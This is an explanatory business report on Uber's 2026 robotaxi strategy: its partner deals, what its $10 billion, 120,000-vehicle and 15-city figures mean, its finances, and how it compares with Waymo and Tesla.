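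The launch schedule also makes it unlikely that Uber will have 100,000 cars by the end of 2027. Uber expects the first cars with Nvidia's software to launch that year in only Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and to reach 28 cities by 2028.

S&P Global Mobility's forecast makes the earlier deadline look even less realistic. It expects worldwide sales of Level 4 vehicles for ride services to rise from fewer than 10,000 in 2025 to about 500,000 in 2035. If sales grew by the same percentage every year, they would total no more than about 47,000 from 2025 through 2027. Uber would need more than twice that many for its network alone.

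### The other partners

Most of Uber's other deals follow the older pattern, in which the partner provides a working robotaxi and Uber provides riders. The Next Web's *Uber and Rivian strike $1.25bn robotaxi deal* puts Waymo, Avride and Zoox in this group. The table, based on S&P Global Mobility's overview and Khosrowshahi's comments in August 2026, lists the cities where other partners were already on Uber's app or planned to join it.

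| Partner | What it brings | Cities on Uber |
|---|---|---|
| WeRide, China | Robotaxis with its own driving system | Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh, in service |
| Avride, United States | Robotaxis with its own driving system | Dallas, since 2025 |
| Zoox, owned by Amazon | A purpose-built robotaxi with its own driving system | Las Vegas, planned for 2026 |
| Wayve, Britain | Driving software for other companies' cars | London and Tokyo, planned for 2026 |
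| Baidu, China | Robotaxis with its own driving system | London, planned for 2026 |
| Pony.ai, China, and Verne, Croatia | Pony.ai's driving system and Verne's local service | Zagreb, planned for 2026 |
| Volkswagen, Germany | The ID. Buzz AD, a self-driving electric van | Los Angeles, planned for 2026 |

Wayve supplies software for cars that other companies make, so its approach is closer to Nuro's than to Zoox's. In London, Uber plans to use electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with Wayve's software, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Tokyo service pairs Wayve with Nissan. Uber has also signed up Autobrains, an Israeli developer of driving software.

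Several partners are targeting the same cities. Wayve and Baidu both plan to start in London, and by 2028 Uber could have Nuro, Nvidia and Rivian systems in the San Francisco area. The deals therefore add fewer cities than their number might suggest, but the overlap helps Uber. If one developer has to suspend its service, another may be able to cover some of its trips. A developer also has less power to demand a larger share of the fare if Uber can send the rider to a rival. When an analyst asked about Waymo in August, Khosrowshahi said Uber did not want to depend on one partner.

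### Uber Autonomous Solutions and AV Labs

Many of these developers know much more about driving software than about running taxis. Uber offers such companies a package of services called Uber Autonomous Solutions, which S&P Global Mobility says covers infrastructure, the rider's experience and fleet operations. Uber has separately set aside more than $100 million for charging hubs.

These services should be cheaper if several partners share them. In London, Wayve's and Baidu's cars could in principle use the same chargers, cleaners and support staff, and Uber could keep a depot busy even if one partner's fleet grew slowly. Sharing would also make it harder for a partner to leave, because a developer switching to its own app would first have to replace Uber's depots and workers.

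AV Labs helps partners with the driving system itself and is putting hundreds of sensor-equipped cars on the road. S&P Global Mobility says the team focuses on complex situations and turns the recordings into training data for driving systems.

Developers especially need recordings of rare events. In August, Khosrowshahi mentioned several things that had caused trouble for self-driving cars, including school buses, emergency vehicles and power cuts that put out the traffic lights. A developer with 20 cars on the road for ten hours a day would wait more than a year, on average, to see an event that happens once in every 100,000 hours of driving.

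A bigger collection makes such events much easier to find. Uber and Nvidia plan to gather more than 3 million hours of driving data for a "data factory" that uses Nvidia's Cosmos, a set of AI models that simulate the physical world. That much data would contain about 30 examples of an event that happens once in 100,000 hours. Collecting 3 million hours would take 500 cars about 600 days if each recorded for ten hours a day.

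One dataset can serve several developers because it costs little to copy and isn't used up. Without a shared dataset, each developer would have to send out its own cars to record the same streets. Sharing may benefit companies like Wayve most. According to SiliconANGLE, most driving systems use separate AI models to recognise objects, make decisions and turn those decisions into steering instructions, while Wayve uses a single neural network. Such a network learns to drive from examples, so it needs a great many, including unusual ones.

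The recordings will suit some partners better than others. A camera on the roof records a junction differently from one behind the windscreen, so a developer may have to adapt data from Uber's sensors before training its own system on it. Recordings also cannot show how a pedestrian would have reacted if the car had braked sooner or taken another path. Developers need simulations and tests with their own cars for that.

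Sharing the data also serves Uber's interest in having more than one or two strong developers to bargain with. Uber could therefore gain more by using the data to increase competition than by selling it.

### Adding up the deals

The figures that Uber and its partners have given for the Lucid, Rivian and Stellantis deals and the charging hubs add up to much less than Uber's totals. The table counts the Rivian deal's conditional payments in full but leaves out its option for another 40,000 cars.

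| | Dollars | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid | $500 million | 35,000 |
| Rivian | Up to $1.25 billion | 10,000 |
| Stellantis | Not counted here | 5,000 |
| Charging hubs | More than $100 million | None |
| Total for these deals | About $1.85 billion | 50,000 |
| Uber's total in August 2026 | More than $10 billion | About 120,000 |
| Difference | About $8.15 billion | About 70,000 |

Only $800 million of Uber's money for shares in Lucid and Rivian is independent of Rivian's later milestones. Uber's stake in Nuro would add several hundred million dollars to the total, and its investments in other developers would add more.

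Buying the cars could account for another large part. If Uber paid $75,000 for each of the 10,000 Gravitys and $50,000 for each of the other 35,000 Lucids and Rivians, it would spend about $2.5 billion.

The second price is a rough assumption, because neither carmaker's robotaxi version is in production and the self-driving equipment could raise the price. Adding the resulting $2.5 billion or so to the $1.85 billion gives about $4.35 billion, less than half of Uber's total. Uber's share would be smaller if fleet operators or outside investors bought some of the cars.

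Krishnamurthy has said that most of the $10 billion consists of investments Uber had already announced with its partners, and that the total includes support for fleet operations, property and carmakers. The remaining $5.65 billion or so would have to cover the stakes in Nuro and other developers, further vehicles, depots, and any future deals. It is unclear from the figures above how much goes to each.

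The missing 70,000 vehicles are also hard to attribute to specific partners. Even if Uber counted all 40,000 in Rivian's option, which nobody has committed to buy, it would still need 30,000 from other partners. Uber also can't be adding Nvidia's full target of 100,000 to the Lucid and Rivian orders, because the total would be 145,000. It may count some cars with Nvidia's technology, such as the 5,000 from Stellantis, but Nvidia's target and the 120,000 committed vehicles must either overlap or measure different things.

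The delivery dates are clearer for Lucid and Rivian. Of the 45,000 cars ordered from them, only the 10,000 Lucid Gravitys are due to start arriving before 2028.

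## What Uber announced and what the figures mean (5 August 2026)

Uber published its second-quarter results on the morning of 5 August 2026. In two neighbouring paragraphs of the prepared remarks, Khosrowshahi gave three figures about robotaxis: $10 billion, 120,000 cars and 15 cities. Each figure measures something different, and only the number of cities had a firm date. Several news outlets wrongly merged them into a single plan to spend $10 billion on putting 120,000 cars in 15 cities.

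| Figure | What it counts | Who is committing it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10 billion | Shares in partners, infrastructure and promises to take vehicles | Uber | "Over the coming years" |
| About 120,000 | Vehicles promised to Uber's network | Uber's partners | "Over the coming years" |
| 7, rising to as many as 15 | Cities with self-driving cars on the app | Uber and its partners | End of 2026 |

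### Money, vehicles and cities

Khosrowshahi wrote that Uber expects to commit the $10 billion "across equity investments, infrastructure, and vehicle offtake commitments". Uber can meet an offtake commitment by finding another buyer for the car instead of paying for it. Neither he nor Krishnamurthy said whether the $10 billion includes the full price of cars under these commitments or only what Uber expects to pay itself.

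The vehicles come from other companies. Khosrowshahi said that "partners have now committed approximately 120,000 vehicles to the Uber network". A commitment could mean that a developer will bring robotaxis it owns, or that a carmaker will build robotaxis for Uber to buy.

Reporters had some reason to link the two figures, because part of the money is meant to support some of the vehicles. On Uber's call that morning, Krishnamurthy said that many of the 120,000 were an example of how Uber would use its own finances to get services started. But Uber can support a fleet without buying it, for instance by paying for a depot or by guaranteeing an order that an outside investor later takes over.

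Khosrowshahi had already given the target of 15 cities on Uber's earnings call of 4 February, according to Smart Cities Dive. In August he wrote "as many as 15", which makes 15 the most Uber expected, although on the call he twice left out "as many as".

He listed the San Francisco Bay Area, Las Vegas, London, Tokyo and Zagreb among the launches still to come. Transport Topics' *Uber outlook hits estimates as Brazil competition slows trips* added Los Angeles, Zurich and Madrid. If all eight were new to the app, they would bring the total to exactly 15. Uber therefore had little room for delays unless it had other launches planned, and Khosrowshahi did mention "potentially more".

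A city can also count toward the total with very few cars. London's transport authority, Transport for London, had cleared 15 of Wayve's Fords to carry passengers, each with a safety operator. More than 100,000 people had signed up to be among the first riders, according to The Next Web's *Uber says it's building "the world's largest platform for autonomous vehicles"*.

### How the headlines combined them

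TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) is the clearest example of the mistake. TechSpot also wrote that Uber expected to serve "at least 15 cities" in 2026, but Uber had given 15 as the maximum. The Daily Upside's *Uber Promises to Spend $10 Billion On Robotaxis as Growth Disappoints Investors* called 120,000 driverless vehicles a "near-term goal".

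Even the financial press reported the figures imprecisely. Acento's *Uber se compromete a invertir US$10 mil millones* (2026), a Spanish translation of a Financial Times story, reported that Uber would use the $10 billion to deploy 120,000 driverless vehicles. The Next Web credited the Financial Times with a figure of 120,000 vehicles across 15 or more cities.

The vehicle and city figures shouldn't be combined. If Uber spread 120,000 cars over 15 cities, each would have 8,000. The 700 vehicles that Uber expects on its network at the end of 2026 would give each city about 47. In November, ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) reported that Uber's next target was more than 2,000 self-driving cars by 2027, still less than 2% of 120,000.

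Reuters came closer in *Uber doubles down on robotaxi plans, shares fall on weak profit forecast* (2026), carried by the Canadian broadcaster BNN Bloomberg. It reported that the money would mostly go into shares in self-driving partners and support for fleet operations and vehicle commitments. More accurately, Uber expects to put $10 billion into its robotaxi partners and their fleets, and those partners have promised it 120,000 vehicles. The 15 cities are a separate target for the end of 2026.

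### What Krishnamurthy said about the money

Justin Post of Bank of America asked on the call how the $10 billion would affect Uber's profits. Krishnamurthy replied that Uber would invest it over several years and had already announced most of the investments. He then described two uses for it.

One is buying shares in companies that develop driving software. Uber usually ties these purchases to milestones, which let it follow a developer's progress and put it at the "front of the line" when the system is ready. If Uber put $2.5 billion into shares and its partners kept raising $2.50 from other investors for each dollar from Uber, they would raise another $6.25 billion. That would help keep them in business, but they would need much of it for engineers, computers and testing, so they might not spend any on robotaxis for Uber's network.

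The other use is to get services running by supporting fleet operations, property and orders with carmakers. Krishnamurthy said Uber would do this "selectively".

He put off answering Post's question. He said the fleets would affect profit as they grew, and that Uber would tell investors the size of the effect closer to the time.

The effect depends on what Uber buys. When it buys shares, it exchanges cash for another asset, so its operating profit stays the same, but its net income then rises and falls with the value of the shares. Across all its shareholdings, Uber recorded a pre-tax gain of $1.6 billion in the second quarter and a loss of $476 million in the third, according to Uber and secwatch.observer.

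Cars reduce operating profit more steadily, because Uber would spread their cost over the years it used them. A $75,000 car that lasts five years costs $15,000 a year, so 10,000 of them, a twelfth of the vehicles that partners have committed, would cost $150 million a year. Uber expects depreciation and amortisation, the yearly charge for all its long-lived assets, to be $450 million to $550 million in 2026, and the 10,000 cars would raise that charge by roughly 30%.

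### The same total in April

The press reported a $10 billion figure four months before Uber did. In April 2026, the Financial Times' *Uber commits $10bn to robotaxis in strategy shift* estimated that Uber was on track to invest more than $2.5 billion in shares and spend more than $7.5 billion on fleets over the next few years. It based this on analysts' estimates and people who knew the deals, and noted that the agreements depended on partners reaching deployment milestones. Reuters could not immediately verify the figures and Uber did not immediately comment, according to The Business Standard's *Uber commits $10 billion to robotaxis in strategy shift*.

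The earlier estimate supports Krishnamurthy's statement that most of the investments were already public. The main news in August was that Uber stated the total itself. The two sums may not cover the same things, because Uber includes infrastructure, which the Financial Times did not list separately. Uber also said it "expects to commit" money that the newspaper described as already committed.

The April story may also explain some of the 70,000 vehicles not covered by the Lucid, Rivian and Stellantis orders. According to the story, Waabi, a self-driving truck developer that Uber has invested in, was working with Uber on a deal with a carmaker to equip 25,000 robotaxis. If Uber's total includes those, 45,000 vehicles are still unexplained.

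### Could $10 billion buy 120,000 cars?

Some of the $10 billion is for shares, an amount the Financial Times estimates at $2.5 billion. Dividing the full $10 billion by 120,000 gives about $83,000 a vehicle. The mistaken headlines look plausible because this is close to the $70,000 to $80,000 that Khosrowshahi quoted for the Lucid car. The table uses the Financial Times' estimate to show what would be left after the shares if Uber bought every vehicle itself.

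| Price per car | Cost of 120,000 cars | Left from $10 billion | Left after buying $2.5 billion of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $57,000 | $6.9 billion | $3.1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $70,000 | $8.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.9 billion short |
| $80,000 | $9.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.1 billion short |

After the share purchases, Uber would have $7.5 billion of the $10 billion left. At the Lucid price, that would buy between 94,000 and 107,000 of the 120,000 cars, with nothing left for depots or chargers. Someone else would have to pay for the other 13,000 to 26,000 cars.

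The lowest price in the table comes from the Financial Times, which estimated that Lucid's 35,000 cars, most of them the cheaper Midsize model, would cost Uber at least $2 billion, or about $57,000 each. If all 120,000 cars cost that little, $10 billion would cover both the cars and the shares, with $600 million left over. Uber said "over $10 billion", so the real total could be somewhat higher. These figures alone therefore don't rule out Uber buying the whole fleet.

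Uber's description of the plan is better evidence. Its partners are committing the vehicles, the Lucid and Rivian agreements let fleet operators buy them, and Khosrowshahi expects outside investors to finance much of the rollout. The $7.5 billion for fleets may therefore be closer to what Uber has guaranteed than to what it will pay. If outside investors don't invest, or want a higher return than robotaxis can earn, Uber could have to pay for more of the cars it has promised to take.

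### Can Uber afford it?

Uber's free cash flow in the year to June 2026 was $10.1 billion, about as much as it plans to commit to robotaxis over several years. It aims to spend around half of its free cash flow on share buybacks, which would leave about $5 billion a year. Spreading the $10 billion for robotaxis over four or five years would use $2 billion to $2.5 billion of that a year. Uber could pay this without borrowing if it made no other large purchases.

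Uber has agreed to buy Delivery Hero, a German food-delivery company, and expects to complete the deal in the second half of 2027. In the second quarter, it spent about $4 billion building an economic interest of roughly 37% in Delivery Hero and another $510 million buying its own shares. Together, these purchases exceeded its free cash flow of $2.8 billion for the quarter by about $1.7 billion.

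Uber's cash and short-term investments fell to $5.4 billion by the end of June. They were $9.1 billion the previous September, according to eWeek's *Uber's Stock Drops Despite Strong Q3 Earnings*.

BNN Bloomberg put Delivery Hero's price at $14.8 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Uber shares slide on mixed second quarter results, weak guidance* (2026) put it at $13.7 billion. If both figures value the whole company, the remaining 63% would cost about $9 billion. Uber plans to recover $1.6 billion by selling Delivery Hero's businesses in 14 markets where Uber already operates.

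Uber intends to pay for the rest with existing funds and new debt, while keeping its total debt below twice its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. At the third quarter's adjusted earnings of $3.0 billion, or $12 billion a year, that limit would be about $24 billion, including what Uber already owes.

Uber also had investments worth $12.5 billion at the end of June, most of them in listed companies. Selling them may raise less than that, because the total probably includes the Delivery Hero shares Uber had just bought and does not want to sell, and because share prices can fall before Uber needs the money, as Lucid's did.

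The order of the payments helps Uber at first, because it must pay for Delivery Hero in 2027, before most of the Lucid and Rivian robotaxis exist. The costs will begin to overlap in 2028. Uber plans to spend that year preparing to move Delivery Hero onto Uber's technology and to make the main changes in 2029, just as the cheaper Lucids and the Rivians start to arrive.

Investors who watch only free cash flow could miss part of what Uber spends on robotaxis. The measure subtracts only spending on equipment and property, so it falls when Uber buys cars but not when it buys shares in partners.

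Uber's results since August have not weakened its ability to pay. Its adjusted earnings per share were 88 cents in the third quarter, at the top of its forecast, and it expected 95 to 99 cents in the fourth, according to secwatch.observer.

Uber has also been cutting costs. Ehsan (2026), in *Uber Is Cutting 10% of Its Workforce and Betting $10 Billion*, linked job cuts in September to the robotaxi plan. Google lists about 35,000 Uber employees, so a 10% cut would be 3,500 jobs. If each job cost Uber $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $700 million a year, about a third of a $2 billion annual robotaxi budget. In August, however, Krishnamurthy had attributed Uber's slower hiring to better organisation and AI tools, and said the company could put savings back into serving customers and drivers.

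On these figures, Uber can afford $10 billion over several years, but it will be harder to do so while also buying Delivery Hero and returning half its free cash flow to shareholders. Buybacks are the easiest of the three to postpone, and Uber had already cut them sharply in the second quarter. Krishnamurthy promised to rebuild them within "months, not quarters".

### Why the shares fell

Uber's shares closed 5.3% lower on 5 August, according to SiliconANGLE. The Next Web reported that they fell as much as 6% earlier in the day, Uber's worst in six months. The Daily Upside reported a fall of nearly 8%, which doesn't fit the other reports.

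The robotaxi plan was one of several possible causes. Uber forecast adjusted earnings of 84 to 88 cents a share for the third quarter, while analysts expected 89 cents, according to BNN Bloomberg. Second-quarter revenue was about $50 million, or less than half a percent, below expectations. Uber also made slightly fewer trips than analysts had predicted, which it blamed on Brazil, where food-delivery companies were competing for the motorcycle couriers who also carry Uber's passengers. It also expected exchange rates to reduce its reported growth.

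A 5% fall is unusual for such small misses, but Uber's investors were already nervous. The shares had fallen 12% in 2026 before the results, a drop Transport Topics linked to doubts about Uber's future once robotaxis become common. There had also been reports that Waymo might end its partnership with Uber, and Waymo had given notice that it wanted to end their exclusive arrangement in Austin and Atlanta in 2028. Khosrowshahi said he expected the two companies to keep working together in both cities in 2027.

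The $10 billion may have added to these doubts. *Uber*, by analysts at the Hungarian bank OTP, says the stock market reacted badly to the sum even though Uber had already announced many of the partnerships. But the shares were only 1.4% lower in early trading on 5 August, after Uber published its results and the plan. Two days later they rose 6.5% in a day, to $75.02, so the earlier fall doesn't show what investors thought of the robotaxi plan.

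Khosrowshahi responded to the wider worry by saying that Uber was doing well where robotaxis were most common. He said that its trips in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix were growing faster than in the previous quarter, and that its market share there was higher than a year earlier.

His evidence is encouraging, but lower fares may explain part of the growth. Uber had used insurance savings to cut prices in California, and it named Los Angeles and San Francisco among the American cities where prices fell most. Lower fares would attract riders with or without robotaxis on the streets, so the growth alone doesn't show that Uber is safe from Waymo.

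Krishnamurthy argued, more modestly, that much of Uber's American business should face little competition from robotaxi companies for some years, because those companies usually start in big cities. The 20 largest American cities account for only 30% of Uber's US gross bookings and 25% of its US profits.

### What analysts made of the plan

Some investors thought Uber was spending about the right amount. Adam Ballantyne of Cambiar Investors, which owns Uber shares, told Reuters that $10 billion was in line with his thinking. He expected Uber to need billions of dollars over four to five years to support its partners as they grew.

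OTP Bank's analysts warned that the spending would leave less for share buybacks and that investors would have to be patient. They still preferred that Uber invest in the business, and they kept the shares on their list of top picks. They favor Uber partly because it takes less technical and financial risk than companies that develop driving systems. That advantage would shrink if Uber ended up owning most of the cars.

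S&P Global argued in April that owning robotaxis could pay off over the long term. That would require the cars to cost less to buy and run than drivers now receive.

The sceptics worried more about what sort of company Uber would become than about the size of the bill. In the same April Financial Times story, Walter Piecyk of LightShed Partners described the deals as the first step in a "complete narrative change". He thought Uber was gradually getting investors used to it owning fleets. Uber had lost more than $30 billion from its operations before it became profitable in 2023, and Piecyk saw a risk that it would lose the shareholders who had bought in since.

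Neel Mehta of the investment firm G2 Capital accepted Uber's claim that it could keep robotaxis busier than their owners could alone, but he questioned whether the owners would still find the business attractive after Uber took its share. A developer will accept that share only if the extra trips are worth more than the share itself, so Uber could fill the cars and still have to take a smaller cut.

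Nick Jones of the bank BNP Paribas doubted that developers would need Uber in the long run, since they could sell rides directly. He also asked whether Uber could cut its spending on fleets after it had started, or would always need more capital. The Rivian and Lucid agreements give Uber some ways to withdraw before it buys the cars, but afterwards it can only keep them busy or sell them, and there may be few buyers for used robotaxis with outdated driving systems.

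## How Uber compares with Waymo and Tesla (2026)

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In November 2026 it had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities and made more than 500,000 trips a week, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Tesla's service is much smaller but growing faster. Uber expects to end the year with fewer robotaxis on its network than either company, and most of the robotaxis on Uber's network probably belong to Waymo.

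| | Waymo | Tesla | Uber's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 4,000 | More than 1,300 | 700 expected at the end of 2026 |
| Cities | 14 | 8, of which 7 have driverless service | 7 in August, with as many as 15 planned by the end of 2026 |
| Rides a week | More than 500,000 | Nearly 70,000 driverless rides in mid-October (estimate) | About 147,000 if 700 vehicles each make 30 trips a day |
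| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million on average from April to June | 558,000 in its best week up to mid-October | 406,000 in Austin from April to June, all in Waymo's cars |
| Money | $16 billion raised in February 2026 | Tesla's own funds | More than $10 billion, to be committed over several years |
| Announced plans | London, and its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028 | 1 million robotaxis, a goal in Elon Musk's pay package | More than 2,000 vehicles by 2027; partners have committed about 120,000 with no firm date |

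The Waymo and Uber columns overlap, because riders in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber.

### Waymo's fleet

About two-thirds of Waymo's cars are in three areas. In September, the San Francisco area had more than 1,200, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each, according to Bloomberg estimates reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026). In late October, Waymo said it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

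Herger's estimate of 4 million Waymo rides a month is almost certainly too high. Herger took a figure of 1.4 million rides a month in the Bay Area and scaled it up to the national fleet. California's regulator counted 1.53 million Waymo rides in the whole state in September, Waymo's busiest month there, so the 1.4 million was probably a statewide figure. Bloomberg's figure of 500,000 rides a week comes to about 2.2 million a month.

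California is Waymo's largest market. Hubbard (2026) calculated in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo made about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Most of that growth came before the spring. Weekly rides in September were only 8% above the April peak, and they fell between April and September, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

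Waymo's cars also drove many more miles without passengers in the third quarter. They covered 18% more miles in California than in the second quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, and the share of those miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than riders, sent cars to prepare new areas, or distributed them badly while the freeways were reopening. If Waymo did add cars faster than riders, Uber could help by supplying more riders.

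### Tesla's fleet

Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025, with 10 to 12 Model Y cars and a safety operator in each. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without safety operators. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla's total driverless mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to more than 1 million by 3 September. In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin alone.

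Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest" in response to a chart comparing Tesla's latest week in Austin with Waymo's second-quarter average there of 406,000 miles a week. The periods differed because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months late. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that Waymo still drove about seven times as many driverless miles nationwide. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did on its whole network.

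Fort Worth became Tesla's seventh driverless city on 2 November, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (闫, 2026) lists eight cities, but its count includes California, which is not on the driverless list. Tesla has therefore expanded mainly in states with fewer restrictions.

The number of Tesla cars running without a safety operator is less certain. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 cars in early December, which probably includes cars with operators. Mileage allows a rough check. Waymo's cars average about 1,000 miles a week each nationwide and about 1,350 in Austin. At those rates, Tesla would have needed only about 400 to 550 driverless cars to cover 558,000 miles in its best week. The number could be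 higher if each Tesla drives less, and Tesla has probably added cars since October.

The ride estimate in the table uses the same method. Waymo's cars in California drive about eight miles per ride, including miles without a passenger, so 558,000 miles would be nearly 70,000 rides.

Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but did not say whether that included miles with a safety operator. To reach 10 million driverless miles by then, Tesla would have had to average at least 840,000 a week from mid-October, one and a half times its previous record. It may have done this, since its Austin mileage had grown 30% in one week, but the total more likely includes some supervised driving.

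Tesla's next step is the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. It carries riders in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on 10 December. Tesla's target of 1 million robotaxis is a condition of Musk's pay rather than a production schedule, and its current fleet is about 0.1% of that number.

Tesla sells rides only through its own app, so its growth does not add cars to Uber's network. Tesla matters most to Uber in Austin, where Tesla's robotaxis now drive about as much as Waymo's and Uber cannot yet add another developer's robotaxis.

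### How the Waymo partnership weakened

Waymo has not announced a new city with Uber since the Atlanta service opened in June 2025. Instead, it has launched in one city after another on its own app. TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal* noted that Uber's shares tended to fall with each launch.

Waymo and Uber then ended their oldest arrangement, which had put Waymo's cars on Uber's app in Phoenix since 2023. The cars were gone from the app by late June 2026, according to *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026). The Financial Times dated the split to May, according to *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of its story.

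On 24 July Uber confirmed that Waymo had given notice that it plans to offer rides through its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028. Waymo's cars will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the current contract ends, so riders should be able to book a Waymo through either company for at least four months. Headlines saying that Waymo had cut ties with Uber were therefore premature, although nothing obliges Waymo to renew the contract.

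Uber presented the notice as partly good news. A spokesperson said the end of exclusivity would let Uber bring other developers' cars to the two cities, which it would be "prepared to do". The deal had evidently restricted Uber as well as Waymo. But Uber's shares closed more than 4% lower that day, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*.

Uber and Waymo had been arguing for some time about how to run the service. According to IT之家's summary, Waymo complained about the routes Uber planned for Waymo's cars and about how clean the cars were, while Uber complained that it had too little say over how they were deployed. People familiar with the matter blamed Uber's routing for a group of Waymo cars getting lost in Atlanta in May. Uber had written to Waymo about Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses. When one company makes the driving system and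 another runs the fleet, each can blame the other for a bad ride, and Uber's other partnerships divide the work in much the same way.

Uber and Waymo have each lobbied for rules that would hurt the other. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers should make at least 85% of the trips on any platform offering robotaxis during a three-year pilot. Waymo has no human drivers, so it could not meet that rule through its own app and would probably have to work with Uber or a similar company. *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026) describes a similar campaign in Washington, DC. Waymo has supported high permit fees for new robotaxi operators, which it can pay more easily with its $16 billion than the start-ups Uber depends on can.

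Uber's proposed law would push developers towards its network, which casts some doubt on its claim that they will want to use it. Uber would have less reason to ask for the law if it were confident that developers would come by choice, though it can also argue that the law would protect drivers' work.

On Uber's August call, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Khosrowshahi about Uber's relationship with Waymo. Khosrowshahi called it a "very, very important partner" and praised its product and the work on the ground. He also said that robotaxis were spreading slowly enough to give Uber time to develop other partners and create "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials". In other words, Uber hopes to have enough developers on its app by 2028 to get good terms from all of them, including Waymo.

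Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in November that the company had worked with partners early on because it lacked scale. This was "a little bit of a crapshoot" for riders, she said, because they might or might not get a Waymo. She said people who used Waymo's app in San Francisco wanted the same app in other cities, and added, "It's important for us to have that relationship with the rider."

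The uncertainty she complained about is part of the design of Uber's hybrid network, which can send a rider either a human driver or a robotaxi. That works well if riders don't mind which they get, but Waymo is betting that many of them do.

Uber also has more to lose than Waymo if the partnership ends. When the companies announced the Austin and Atlanta service, they said the fleet would grow to hundreds of cars. By September, Waymo had more than 300 cars in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta, and the Austin service area had grown from 37 square miles at launch to 150. Those 500 or so cars are about an eighth of Waymo's fleet. Szumski reported in November that Uber expects to have 700 robotaxis at the end of the year. If that total includes the Waymo cars, they make up about 70% of it.

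Uber has until May 2028 to replace them. Its next target is more than 2,000 robotaxis by 2027, according to ABC Bourse. Reaching that target would leave Uber much less exposed if most of the new cars came from other developers.

### Many suppliers or one winner

Khosrowshahi expects many companies to develop good driving systems, as happened with AI models, and to sell rides through Uber as well as through their own apps. But they could develop good systems and still sell rides only through their own apps.

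In August he had new evidence that Waymo would not have the market to itself. In the week before the call, Wayve had received a permit in Britain, Zoox had won approval to expand its robotaxi service, and Nvidia had released Alpamayo, a driving model that other companies can download and adapt. Tesla's growth since then also supports his view.

But Tesla's example weakens Uber's argument. Waymo and Tesla have the largest driverless fleets in the United States, both have their own apps, and only Waymo has ever put its cars on Uber's. The comparison with AI has the same weakness. Several strong models emerged, but the companies that made the best-known ones built popular apps of their own to reach customers directly.

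Uber's case for the second prediction is that robotaxi companies with idle cars have a reason to take riders through other apps as well as their own. Hotels similarly sell rooms through booking sites as well as their own websites, because paying a commission is better than leaving a room empty. Waymo's rising empty mileage in California suggests that even the market leader has cars to fill.

Uber says it can keep those cars busier, often with daily trip counts in the mid-20s to low 30s. Waymo's whole fleet averages about 18 trips per car per day, based on Bloomberg's figures of 500,000 trips a week and 4,000 cars. Mileage in Austin also supports Uber's claim, since Waymo's cars there drive about a third further each week than its national average.

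These comparisons probably make Uber look better than it is. The national fleet includes cars that are in the workshop, still being tested, or in cities that opened only in September, and Khosrowshahi chose which of Uber's numbers to mention. Austin also had few Waymos for its size, and a small fleet is easier to keep busy than a large one. Waymo might have done just as well there with its own app.

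Even so, the gap would be worth a lot to a developer if it were real. Suppose Uber could increase a car's daily trips from 18 to 25 at the same average fare. The owner would earn more with Uber than without it as long as Uber kept less than 28% of each fare. The true limit is lower, because the extra seven trips use electricity and add wear to the car.

A developer with a popular app can do better by using both its own app and Uber's. It can fill its cars from its own app when demand is high and offer Uber only the rest. Uber would then get the most robotaxis in quiet hours, when it already has human drivers waiting for work, and the fewest on Friday nights. Khosrowshahi would be right that developers sell through both apps, but Uber would get the least valuable part of the business.

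Waymo is already trying to get riders to open its own app first. In June it introduced Premier, an invitation-only membership for its most frequent riders (Waymo, 2026). For a monthly fee, members get priority when the app assigns cars and 10% back in credit towards later rides. Members who have paid the fee and built up credit have good reason not to open Uber's app. Uber uses its Uber One membership the same way.

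Smaller developers are in a weaker position. A company with 50 cars in a new city cannot offer short waits across a wide area, so few people would install its app, and without riders it cannot easily afford more cars. Uber can send it trips from the first day. This is probably Uber's most convincing argument, but it applies best while a developer is small. Mawakana described Waymo's partnership with Uber in much the same way, as something Waymo needed before it had scale. If other developers follow the same path, Uber would have to keep replacing those that outgrow it.

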